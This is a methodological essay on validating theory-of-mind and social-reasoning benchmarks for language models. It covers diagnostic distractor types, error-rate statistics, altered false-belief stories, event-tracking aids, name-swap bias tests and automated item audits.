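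In this first study, participants answered in their own words. The 19 people with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis on the autism spectrum, averaged 24.4 correct answers, compared with 34.8 for 20 people of similar age and IQ. Dziobek and colleagues then modeled the distractors in a multiple-choice version on the wrong answers. Each question has one distractor that reads too much into the character's mind, one that reads too little, and one that explains the behavior without any mental state. For the Sweden scene, the three distractors might be that Sandra is plotting to embarrass Michael, that she is curious about his travels, and that Sweden is a popular place for a vacation.

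A distractor is more likely to tempt somebody if it is based on a real mistake. Benchmark builders could collect such mistakes by first asking models open-ended questions, then turn the most common wrong answers into options.

The hardest distractor to write is the one for test-takers who read too much into a scene, because describing a complicated motive tends to take a complicated sentence, which stands out. According to *Theory of mind in women with borderline personality disorder or schizophrenia*, the developers took care to make the character's mental state complex, not the language.

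The total score separated the two groups very well. A randomly chosen person from the comparison group would outscore a randomly chosen person with Asperger syndrome about 98% of the time. *Development and Initial Validation of the Japanese Version* reports a figure of 80% for a recent Japanese version. But a total score that separates the groups well doesn't show that the three types of wrong answer mean what their names suggest.

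Evidence on the error types is mixed. Several studies have linked reading too much into others with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships. In *Hypermentalizing as a marker of borderline personality disorder in Italian adolescents*, the number of such errors correlated at 0.30 with ratings of the disorder. The correlation for reading too little was −0.26 but not statistically significant. Other studies, in adults, had linked the disorder with reading too little or ignoring mental states. *Hypermentalizing and Borderline Personality Disorder* (2022) pooled 36 studies to see whether reading too much is specific to the disorder, and Sharp, Barr and Vanwoerden (2025), in *Hypermentalizing*, report that it isn't. A type of error on the MASC may therefore reflect a real habit without identifying its cause.

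*Diagnostic Assessment with Ordered Multiple-Choice Items* introduced a format in which each option corresponds to a stage in how students' understanding develops. A social version could extend the marble story. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves. Anne moves it to the box, unaware that Sally is watching through the window. After both have gone, Tom moves it to a drawer. The test-taker is then asked where Anne thinks Sally will look.

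| Option | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|
| Drawer | Keeps track of the marble, but of nobody's beliefs |
| Box | Keeps track of what Sally believes, but not of what Anne thinks Sally believes |
| Basket (correct) | Keeps track of what Anne thinks Sally believes |

The story fixes what each option means, which is a big advantage over questions about motives. Even so, a model might choose "drawer" only because the story mentions it last. A benchmark builder would need several such stories that mention the places in different orders before drawing conclusions about a model's level.

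### Five types of trap in SocialReasonBench

SocialReasonBench, which Huang and colleagues released in August 2026, applies diagnostic options to video game clips with a median length of 85 seconds. Gemini models built most of the benchmark. One model picked out socially important moments from the game's scripts and located them in recordings of people playing. Another recorded what happened in each clip and what the player's other choices would have led to. A third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the questions and options. This produced 730 candidate clips, which the researchers cut to 532 by removing near-duplicates and checking the rest.

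The researchers replaced the names of people, places and organizations to make it harder for models to answer from memory of online guides to the game. For example, the character Connor became "Agent Alpha".

Each item has five distractors, one for each of five types of error, which Huang and colleagues call traps. An option must meet three conditions to count as a given type.

In the clip used for the paper's main example, Agent Alpha is asked during a tense negotiation to send away a police helicopter, and agrees. The question is what would most directly have happened if Alpha had refused. The correct answer, taken from the game's other branch, is that the helicopter's continued presence would have put the other character under more psychological pressure. The table gives the conditions for each type, with examples invented for this question. Only the knowledge example is based on an option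 described in the paper.

| Type | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Mentions something visible, such as a tear or a smile; reads an emotion into it; the game's record contradicts that reading | His tears show remorse, so he would have surrendered |
| Logic | Claims an event or causal link that isn't in the clip; sounds plausible; the clip contradicts it | He would have stayed calm because Alpha had already sent the snipers away |
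| Interpretation | Mentions a real action; gives it an extreme social or moral meaning; the action was really tactical | He would have seen that Alpha's slow approach was a form of torture |
| Knowledge | Brings in a rule from outside the game; treats it as decisive; the game lacks or contradicts that rule | The wind from the rotors would have disrupted the police operation |
| Attribution | Blames a personality trait; the real cause was pressure from the situation; ignores visible constraints | He would have broken down because he is unstable by nature |

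GPT-4o chose the knowledge option, which relied on assumptions about real police operations. A second question starts from the branch in which Alpha refuses and asks what caused the other character's breakdown. The correct answer is Alpha's refusal, but the model often chose the attribution option, which attributes the breakdown to the character's personality. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their personality and overlook their situation.

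The generator didn't always follow these conditions, even though they look precise. Another item about the same scene asks what earlier action gave Alpha better things to say. The correct option is that Alpha had examined the tablets of the hostage and her father in their apartment. The visual option is that Alpha noticed the approaching helicopter and its noise, which unlocked new lines of dialogue. This option doesn't read an emotion into anything visible, so it fails the second condition for its type. It claims a false causal link, so it fits the logic type better.

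Two of the types also overlap, since an interpretation option can present an action as cruel and an attribution option can name cruelty as a trait. The researchers audited the items' clips, questions and gold labels, but the only check they describe on the types is a checklist that the generator applied to its own output.

### How to read the trap fall rate

Huang and colleagues summarize a model's errors with the trap fall rate:

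TFR(k) = wrong answers that chose a type k option / all wrong answers

Because every item has one distractor of each type, the five rates add up to 100%. A model that guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer should have a rate of about 20% for each type, whatever its accuracy.

These rates are noisy because they are calculated from the errors alone. A model with 80% accuracy gets about 106 of the 532 items wrong, so the standard error of a 20% share of those errors is √(0.2 × 0.8/106), or 3.9 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 5.5 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

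Singling out the largest of the five shares exaggerates chance patterns. Suppose the 106 errors split into 31 visual, 21 logic, 18 interpretation, 22 knowledge and 14 attribution. The visual share is 29%, compared with the 20% expected by chance, but a chi-square test of all five counts gives 7.5, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. With eight models and five types there are 40 shares, and about two of them should be roughly two standard errors or more from 20% even if every model picks its wrong options at random.

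A model can also have a higher share of one type of error than another model while making fewer errors of that type. If one model makes 200 errors, 50 of them visual, its visual share is 25%. If another makes 100 errors, 35 of them visual, its share is 35%, although it chooses the visual option less often. The MASC avoids this problem by counting the errors of each type instead of dividing by the total. A benchmark can easily report both counts and shares.

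### What the models got wrong

The table combines the published scores into two groups of questions. The last column also includes 115 items about relationships and moral dilemmas. Random guessing would score 16.7% on average.

| Who answered | Input | Intentions, behavior and emotions (272 items) | Causes and counterfactuals (145 items) | All 532 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video with sound | 90.8% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
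| Gemini 3 Pro | Video with sound | 72.8% | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video with sound | 69.1% | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32 silent frames | 78.3% | 53.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 silent frames | 75.4% | 57.9% | 64.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 32 silent frames | 69.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Video with sound | 64.0% | 37.2% | 49.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Video with sound | 56.3% | 26.9% | 41.0% |
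| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | Video with sound | 34.6% | 27.6% | 30.8% |

Six of the eight models scored significantly lower on questions about causes and counterfactuals than on questions about intentions, behavior and emotions. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro and ARC-Hunyuan-Video, the weakest model. People's scores fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. Missing sound can't fully explain the models' drop, because Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o had sound and their scores still fell by 27 and 29 points.

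Several of these models are old. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from mid-2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy by about 6 points, with the largest losses on emotions and causes, so some items depend on what people say or how they say it. But the model still got about two thirds of the items right without sound. GPT-4o, which had only silent frames, even beat Gemini 3 Pro on intentions, behavior and emotions, possibly because the text of those items gives away much of the answer.

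GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose the wrong options for knowledge and visual errors, while the smaller open-weight model tended more toward those for logic errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models rely on outside knowledge, film conventions and striking visual cues, and that the smaller one has trouble keeping track of events.

The difference in input could explain part of this pattern equally well. A model given video without dialogue has little evidence besides faces and gestures, so it might choose more visual options even if it would weigh the evidence sensibly with sound.

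The models also made their errors on different kinds of questions. About half of Gemini 3 Pro's errors were on questions about intentions, behavior and emotions, compared with a third of GPT-4o's. If visual options are especially likely to be chosen in questions about emotions, Gemini's visual rate would be higher even if both models were equally likely to choose each individual option. Comparing rates within each kind of question would largely remove this problem, but it would leave even fewer errors to count.

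### Other reasons to choose an option

A model may choose one type of option more often because those options are better written. If the generator were good at inventing rules that sound authoritative but bad at inventing events, knowledge options would attract more wrong answers from everyone, including people who never apply outside rules to a story. The 20% expected from blind guessing would then be the wrong comparison.

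A better comparison is with the same model's choices without the clip. If 35% of its errors are on knowledge options with the clip and 34% without it, the high rate reflects how attractive those options are as text. If the rate without the clip is 20%, the way the model handles the clip is leading it to the knowledge options. This comparison needs only one more run per model, but Huang and colleagues report neither an options-only test nor one without the clip.

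Such a test would also show how many items a model can solve from the text alone. In the item about the tablets, the background text mentions that Alpha had investigated the apartment, and the correct option says the tablets were there. Neither of the two published distractors mentions the apartment. A model could choose correctly by matching words, without watching anything.

Fixed types also tend to have recognizable wording, which creates a further risk. An attribution option has to name a trait, and a knowledge option has to invoke a rule. The knowledge option in the item about the tablets begins "According to standard synthetic agent negotiation protocols", and every model is instructed to disregard real-world knowledge, so a model can reject this option without knowing what happened. If it can rule out both the knowledge and attribution options from their wording, guessing among the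 other four raises its expected score from 16.7% to 25%.

A model that rules out options by their wording also has a distorted error profile. The model in this example never chooses a knowledge or attribution option, so its errors are split equally among the other three types. Its visual rate of 33% would not justify concluding that it has a weakness for visual cues, nor would its attribution rate of zero show that it understands well how situations affect people.

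A builder can make this strategy less useful by writing some items in which a personality trait or an outside rule is the correct answer. In SocialReasonBench, an option that meets the conditions for the attribution type is always wrong, so a model can reject every explanation based on personality without lowering its score. People do sometimes act because of their character traits, and a model that always rules this out has a social weakness that the benchmark can't detect.

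The generator belongs to the same family as two of the tested models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This may make the two models more likely to choose correct options because the wording resembles their own, or to choose distractors that resemble their own mistakes. Huang and colleagues repeated their comparison of question types without the two Gemini models, and five of the remaining six still did significantly worse on causes and counterfactuals. That supports their main finding about accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the shared family affects the Gemini models' scores or the types of error they make.

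### Testing whether a distractor attracts more than chance

Before interpreting why models choose a diagnostic option, a builder should check that they choose it unusually often. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) made this check for a benchmark of 800 visual puzzles, with tasks such as mentally rotating a shape or predicting where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper. Many distractors represent particular mistakes, such as confusing a mirror image with a rotation. The paper's main text presents a model's choice of distractor as evidence of how it approached the problem.

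In the appendix, Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' wrong answers in the rotation and paper-folding tasks favored the distractor most similar to the correct answer. Each item had four options, and one of the three distractors closely resembled the correct one. If models picked their wrong answers at random, a third would fall on that distractor. Models did not choose it significantly more often than that in rotation (chi-square test, p = 0.44) or paper folding (p = 0.52). People's wrong answers did favor it in paper folding (p = 0.014) and, less clearly, in rotation (p = 0.073).

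Because answers to the same item tend to be correlated, the researchers also tested each item separately and fitted a model that grouped answers by item. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no item on which the similar distractor was chosen reliably more often than expected by chance. In the grouped analysis, the odds of choosing the similar distractor were 1.17 times those expected by chance for rotation and 1.09 times for paper folding, but neither differed significantly from chance.

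Sinha and colleagues conclude that the wrong answers are spread roughly evenly, but their data can rule out only a very strong attraction to the similar distractor, not a moderate one. Based on the reported standard errors, the 95% interval for that distractor's share of errors is about 26% to 50% for rotation and 28% to 43% for paper folding, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Pooling the models may also hide differences between them. On the rotation task, the similar distractor made up between about 27% and 45% of a model's errors, depending on the model. But each task has at most 100 items, so each share has a standard error of about 6 points or more, and much of the range could be noise.

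The models' low accuracy probably explains why their errors were so evenly spread. The best models scored only 36% on rotation and 42% on paper folding, compared with 25% for guessing and about 80% for people. A test taker has to do most of a rotation correctly before a mirror image becomes a tempting mistake. A model that is mostly guessing will choose all the distractors about equally often, so a diagnostic option can't reveal much about its errors.

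The stronger models in SocialReasonBench score far enough above chance that their errors are more informative. The same test would work there with five error types instead of one marked distractor, and with errors grouped by scene as well as by item. Even a clear excess would only be a first step, because the answer key could be faulty. That could explain why DialToM's lay participants nearly always agreed on the same wrong option.

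### How to validate the types

The simplest check is whether people can sort the distractors into their intended types without knowing the labels. A builder could take 50 distractors of each type and give readers the clips and the conditions for each type. Options from different items should be mixed, because readers who know that an item has one option of each type can place the last one by elimination. Readers should also be able to answer "more than one type" or "none". Kappa would measure agreement between their answers and the labels, and a table of the mistakes would show which types they confuse, probably interpretation and attribution.

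Another group should sort the same options without seeing the clips. High agreement among readers who have seen the clips means that the options fit their types, but high agreement among readers who haven't suggests that the wording gives the type away. A logic option should be hard to recognize without the clip, because it is wrong only if the event it describes never happened. The conditions for knowledge and attribution options make recognition almost unavoidable, so those two types need the most rewriting.

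The types of wrong option should also be about equally plausible to people who haven't seen the clip. Comparing the average plausibility of five types across 532 items takes far fewer ratings per option than judging a single item. One rating per wrong option would be 2,660 ratings, or about $430 at the price Palta and colleagues paid. If knowledge options average 3.5 and logic options 2.5, the builder can make the logic options more plausible, or at least avoid reading much into a high rate of knowledge errors.

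A model's written reasoning offers more direct evidence. SocialReasonBench already asks each model to explain its answer, but Huang and colleagues don't report comparing the explanations with the error types. The instructions also ask for the explanation after the choice, so a model that has just chosen "he is unstable by nature" will probably write about instability, whatever led it to that option.

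It would be better to have the model answer in its own words before showing it the options. Readers who don't know which option it chose could name the error in its free answer, and the builder could measure how often their label matches the error type of the chosen option. Showing the options later might change some choices, so this run should be separate from the one that produces the main score.

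A model's choice doesn't always match its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues examined the reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rotation task. In 61% of cases, the model described the right transformation but got the angle wrong or chose the wrong option. If a model reasons correctly but picks a mirror image, the choice doesn't show that it confused rotation with reflection.

A builder can also change the input in a way that should affect one type of error more than the others. Removing the sound should increase the share of visual errors, because the model doesn't receive the hostile words that contradict a friendly gesture. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of mistake in Gemini 3 Pro's muted run but don't give trap fall rates for that run. If the share of visual errors doesn't rise without sound, the visual options probably measure something else.

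Finally, a profile should stay roughly the same on new items. A builder can split the benchmark in half by scene, calculate every model's rates on each half, and check whether models with a high visual rate on one half also have one on the other. Profiles based on few errors will fail this check even if the types are sound. Suppose the models' true visual rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 106 errors per model, only about 62% of the variation in the observed rates would reflect real differences. Raising that to 80% would take 256 errors per model, or 1,280 items for models with 80% accuracy.

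Error profiles become harder to estimate as models improve. At 95% accuracy, a model would make only 27 errors on SocialReasonBench, and if 20% of them were of one type, the standard error of that share would be almost 8 points. A builder who wants error profiles for strong models therefore needs many more items, or items hard enough that those models still get a fair number wrong.

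## Changing the story to see whether the answer follows

A model's answers can depend on the story even if the model doesn't reason about the people in it. Suppose it follows the rule that a person looks wherever they first put the object. Without the story, the input doesn't include that location, so the model's score falls to chance and the benchmark passes every partial-input test. With the story, the model answers "basket" for Sally's marble and gets nearly every standard false-belief item right. Zhong and colleagues found a similar rule for Hi-ToM.

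To detect a model that answers from a template, a tester has to change the story. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble, the correct answer becomes "box", but a model following the template will still answer "basket". Only the story changes in this test, whereas Balepur and Rudinger's pairs kept the options and changed the question. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4's training data probably included older theory-of-mind tests, so classic stories need this check most.

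### Scoring both versions as a pair

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories from an earlier study that had credited GPT-3.5 with theory of mind. In one original story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. In the altered version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn.

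GPT-3.5 had to complete two sentences about Sam. The table shows its most probable completion in each case.

| Sentence to complete | Opaque bag | Transparent bag | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes that the bag is full of ... | chocolate (99%) | chocolate (95%) | No |
| She is delighted to have found the bag. She loves eating ... | chocolate (82%) | popcorn (58%) | Yes |

A pair score gives credit only if the model gets both versions right. GPT-3.5 got three of these four answers right (75%) but only one of the two pairs (50%). Its answers about the transparent bag also contradict each other, since they have Sam expecting chocolate but delighted because she loves popcorn. Even a correct answer changed to "chocolate" when Ullman accidentally typed two spaces instead of one before a sentence.

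The pair score can also separate template matching from guessing. Suppose a model solves a share s of the pairs and applies the template to the rest. The template gets every original right and every altered version wrong, so

average accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2  and  pair score = s

If the model instead guesses between two options on the rest, its average accuracy is the same but its pair score is s + (1 − s)/4. With s = 0.6, both models average 80%, but the template matcher has a pair score of 60% and the guesser 70%.

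Pairs like these also allow a shortcut, because a model could learn that the word "transparent" means the character knows the truth. A third version can test for this with a change that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the bag could be made of thick paper with a transparent handle. Sam still can't see the popcorn, so she should still expect chocolate.

### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

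Ullman tried eight kinds of change, and GPT-3.5 got at least one of the two sentences wrong for each. It still answered "chocolate" when Sam couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply.

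*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) turned these changes into a larger test with 183 questions. On stories that follow the pattern of Sally and the marble, an early version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals, 0% when the containers were transparent, and 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Averaging the original and transparent versions would hide this failure by giving about 49%, while the pair score is zero.

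An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% with transparent containers and 71% with objects on top. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training later models to be helpful may have led them to treat every detail as important. The answer format may also have contributed, because GPT-4 tended to give replies such as "both" or "none of the above", which match neither option.

Newer models handle most of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's changes, so that models couldn't answer by recalling the published ones. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned full credit, and a near miss or a later correction earned half. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each story.

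| Model | Five of the changes (10 stories) | Moved object in plain view (4 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

The last column covers the two changes that GPT-4 had failed completely, transparent containers and objects on top of them. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But the same reasoning models did well on stories like the one about Sam's transparent bag, so they must have some grasp of what a person can see through something transparent.

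The stories themselves may be unclear. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu will look on the chest, and described the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task. Adu will expect to find the flower on the chest until he notices it on the suitcase, so the answer may be right even though the reasoning sounds like template matching. In Ullman's version of this change, the character looks around the room before the question. Claude's step-by-step list of events in Adu's story includes no such look. If the story has none either, both answers are defensible, depending on which moment the question is about. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, so there are no human answers to settle this. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

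### When the altered story is the problem

Ullman later co-wrote the main objection to tests like these. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that an altered story can demand abilities other than theory of mind. Somebody who doesn't know what "transparent" means will get Sam's belief wrong because they lack physical knowledge. Nor should we assume that people would score 100%. In an experiment by Strachan and colleagues, people's scores also fell on altered stories, although less than the models' did.

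The wording can mislead as well. In one of Shapira's items, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". The new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe the drive contains audio. Hu and colleagues argue that the word "confusingly" prepares the reader for a character with a false belief. Ullman's story with transparent containers has a similar flaw. It keeps a sentence from the original about the character not knowing what happened while he was away, which is still true but points toward the old answer.

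In Shapira's test, one author wrote each altered item and another verified it. That would catch obvious mistakes, but an author who knows the purpose of a change may not notice that the story can be interpreted another way. New readers should answer the items, as they should after adversarial filtering. Half could get the original and half the altered version, so nobody can guess the intended answer by comparing the two. If 95% choose the intended answer for the original but only 70% do for the altered version, the altered version needs another edit before anyone uses it to judge a model. For Adu's story, adding a sentence in which he looks around the room might be enough.

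Hu and colleagues also recommend control conditions for the added demands. For Sam's bag, the builder could ask "Can Sam see the popcorn?" before asking what she believes. A model that gets the first question wrong may not have understood the scene. If it gets the first right and the second wrong, it more likely has trouble connecting what Sam sees to what she believes.

Altered items also stop being useful once developers train on them, because a model could learn the published changes one by one without getting better at reasoning about people. Hu and colleagues therefore prefer to test openly available models that stay fixed after release.

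### What a drop in score can prove

Many of the adversarial changes in ToMBench-Hard, the March 2026 benchmark from *Social-R1*, concern what characters can see or know. Human experts score 87% on it according to the paper's text and 89% according to its tables. Three leading models of 2025 score much lower, although they do well on an easier set called ToM-RL:

| Model | ToM-RL | ToMBench-Hard |
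|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 61% |
| o3 | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 56% |

The paper concludes that high scores on conventional benchmarks come from template matching rather than real social reasoning. That may be partly true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The hard items aren't altered versions of the ToM-RL stories, so the two sets differ in much more than whether a template works. The comparison also has no human score for ToM-RL, so we can't tell how much more difficult people find the hard items. Models would score lower on harder or less clear items even if they never used a template.

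If a model is matching templates, its wrong answers should cluster on the option the template gives. A benchmark builder could test this by marking that option in each item and counting how often models choose it, as with the diagnostic options in SocialReasonBench.

Some items may be unclear because of how they were made. One author and a psychology graduate student wrote the stories, questions, options and answers. The paper's main text mentions three independent annotators, but its appendix describes ten graduate students, two of whom answered each item. A group then discussed disagreements and revised the items. If the experts who took the test for the human score came from the same group, that score is probably too high.

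Some of the published examples have doubtful gold labels. In one, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the question is where. The gold label is a museum tour, although the story doesn't mention Ethan's tastes. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which seems more sensible, but the benchmark marked it wrong. Perhaps the invitation was originally meant for the mother. In another item, Mia jokes to Zoe that their sweaty friend Jack has been swimming in the ocean. The options for why she jokes include exaggerating how sweaty he is and making Zoe laugh. Both are surely true, but only the first counts as correct. We can't tell from a few examples how common such items are.

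The results on intentions also suggest that something besides templates is involved. GPT-5 scored only 26% on these 243 items, about what guessing would give with four options, while people scored 90%. The researchers then trained two small models on 700 of the 800 items, rewarding only correct final answers in one version of the training. This is how their accuracy on intention items changed:

| Model | ToMBench-Hard, 39 held-out items | Original ToMBench |
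|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% to 74% | 69% to 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% to 72% | 72% to 75% |

If training had taught the models to understand intentions better in general, their scores on the original ToMBench should have risen clearly too. They may instead have learned ToMBench-Hard's conventions for choosing the correct option. The training also produced large gains on another benchmark, SimpleToM, so some of what the models learned applied beyond ToMBench-Hard. But GPT-5 may have made some of its errors on intentions because it was unfamiliar with those conventions.

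### How much is keeping track of events

A model may also fail because it loses track of what happened, before it reasons about anyone's beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, measured this by giving part of the work to an ordinary computer program. Their method, PDDL-MIND, uses a planning language in which each action has required conditions and resulting effects. They defined seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell.

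A language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of these actions. The program carries out each action whose conditions hold, skips the others, and records the situation after every step. The language model then answers the question from this verified record. In the story of Sally and the marble, the record would include where the marble is after each move and who has seen it there.

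The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MMToM-QA, where the questions are about what a person at home believes or is looking for, and on MuMa-ToM, which involves several people acting and talking.

| Who answered, and from what | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, story with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o, verified record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
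| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, also gained 21 points on the first benchmark and 30 on the second when it used the verified record instead of the story.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they read and track events unreliably, and less because they reason poorly about beliefs. The list of events alone accounts for 16 of GPT-4o's 27 points of improvement on MMToM-QA and 38 of its 47 on MuMa-ToM, so turning the story into clear steps helped more than verifying those steps.

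But as well as tracking objects, the program records which ones each person has seen and which remarks each has heard. A model given this record for Sally's story can look up that she never saw the marble in the box, which is most of what a false-belief question tests. Working out what somebody has seen is arguably part of theory of mind. The gains therefore show that models are unreliable at tracking events and what people know about them, but they don't show that the models' only problem was keeping track of objects and events.

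Questions about goals leave more for the model to infer. In one example, Karen sees chips in the microwave and doesn't take them. The record was correct, but the model concluded that she had been looking for chips. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors and found that 27 were reasoning failures like this one. The other 13 came from a wrong or incomplete record.

Benchmark builders can use the same method on their own items. If a model answers an item correctly once it gets the verified record, the item probably depends mostly on tracking. Items it still gets wrong are better candidates for testing how it reasons about minds, if people agree on the answer.

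Fixed rules can also contain a hidden template. The actions and relations that Yi and colleagues describe don't include seeing through a transparent container. Without such a rule, the program would presumably record that Sam hasn't seen the popcorn, and that record would support the answer "chocolate". A high score with the program's help therefore doesn't guarantee a high pair score.

### Changing only the names

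In most social stories, changing a character's name should not change the answer. An, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SODAPOP*, using a version of BERT that they had trained on Social IQA. They took 50 stories, asked how one would describe a character in each, and gave that character each of 220 names. The names covered four racial or ethnic groups and both genders. A language model generated new distractors by replacing up to three words of the correct option.

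For each name and word, the researchers calculated a success rate, which is how often BERT chose a distractor containing the word over the correct option. BERT chose distractors with "violent" or "innocent" more often when the character had a name typical of African American women, and distractors with "funny" or "loud" more often when the name was typical of European American women.

Each difference was small. For "violent" it was about 4% of the average success rate, or roughly 51% against 49% if that average was 50%. But when an algorithm sorted the names into two groups using only their success rates across 443 words, the groups matched these two sets of women's names with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A method meant to remove racial bias from the model did not change that accuracy.

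BERT got only 60.5% of the original Social IQA development items right, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model's choice of distractor can depend on a detail irrelevant to the question. This matters especially for diagnostic options. If a model picks the option that blames a character's personality more often when the character has a certain kind of name, its rate of attribution errors will depend partly on which names the writers chose.

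A builder can check for this by running each item with several names and counting how often the answer changes. As with option order, the builder should also repeat the unchanged item as a control. This control is also useful when testing other changes that shouldn't matter. For example, *Social-R1* describes adding irrelevant details to 40 stories that its own model and DeepSeek-R1 had both answered correctly. Accuracy on these stories could only fall from 100%, so part of any decline could be ordinary variation between runs.

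People should review even these simple changes. An and colleagues point out that a name sometimes matters, as when a character explains whether her name is spelled "Christine" or "Kristine". If software renames her Maria, the story no longer makes sense, and a changed answer is not evidence of bias.

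## Auditing finished benchmarks with item-writing rules and item statistics

Most researchers use benchmarks that somebody else built, often years ago. They rarely have time to rewrite the stories or recruit new annotators, but they can check each item for known flaws. Teachers have long audited exams this way, comparing each question with a list of writing rules and looking at which students got it right. Both methods also work for language-model benchmarks, with models replacing the students and sometimes the teacher.

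### Nineteen rules from education

BenchMarker, the toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, uses a list of 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. By the standard of that study, a question that breaks two or more rules is unacceptable. The rules fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Make the question clear | Ask one focused question; state the whole problem; use clear language; leave out anything unnecessary |
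| Protect the gold label | Have exactly one best answer; make every distractor plausible |
| Avoid giveaways | Make every option fit the question grammatically; keep options similar in length; don't repeat words from the question in the correct option; avoid logical cues, convergence cues, absolute terms and vague terms |
| Keep the format simple | Put numbers in order; avoid "all of the above", "none of the above", combinations such as "A and B", negative questions and blanks to fill in |

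A logical cue lets a test taker rule out options by common sense. For example, one CommonsenseQA item asks who has blood and parents, and "a person" is the only option that fits the word "who". The other options are a blood bank, a vein, capillaries and a hospital.

A convergence cue arises when a writer makes distractors by varying parts of the correct option. In another item, the options are "an abundance of fire", "absolutely zero snow outside", "a plethora of snow" and "frogs falling from sky". The third option mentions a large quantity, like the first, and snow, like the second, so a guesser who picks the option with the most in common with the others will be right.

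### Language models as judges

For each rule, BenchMarker gives a language model the rule's definition, three items that break it, three that don't, and the item to check. The model passes or fails the item and explains why. Checking one item against all the rules takes 19 requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full audit costs about two cents per item, or roughly $40 for Social IQA's development set. That is less than 1% of the cost of collecting five human plausibility ratings per option.

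For the shortcut check, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the options, choose one, and guess what the question was. A judge then compares each guess with the real question. BenchMarker flags a shortcut if a majority of the models choose the correct option but guess a question that doesn't match. This rule follows from the researchers' view, described earlier, that reconstructing the question is a mostly legitimate way to succeed.

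Balepur and colleagues tested the judges against 8,042 human judgments. About 94% of these concern the writing rules, and over half come from an earlier study of university-level exams. Only 271 concern shortcuts. GPT-5's labels matched the human labels on 82% of those, with a kappa of 0.61. GPT-5 can therefore usually determine whether two questions match, but the annotators didn't judge whether a model had used a cue in the options.

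The judges were less reliable on the writing rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, had a kappa of 0.53 on benchmark items and 0.33 on exam items. The audit therefore used whichever model had done best on each rule.

### What the shortcut flags mean on Social IQA

In a sample of 1,000 Social IQA items, BenchMarker flagged 23% for shortcuts. Ten models then answered the complete items and averaged 80% on both the flagged and the unflagged ones. This seems to suggest that the shortcuts don't help, but the unflagged items include two very different groups. Combining the published figures separates them:

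| Social IQA items | Share of items | Accuracy on the complete item |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the options, not flagged | 29% | about 92% |
| Solved from the options, flagged | 23% | 80% |
| Not solved from the options | 48% | 73% |

The flagged items were 7 points easier than items that models couldn't solve from the options alone. They look no easier than average only because the first group is so easy. Shortcuts may therefore raise scores a little after all. But the options-only test also used three of the ten models, so items that suit those models would tend to be easier in both tests.

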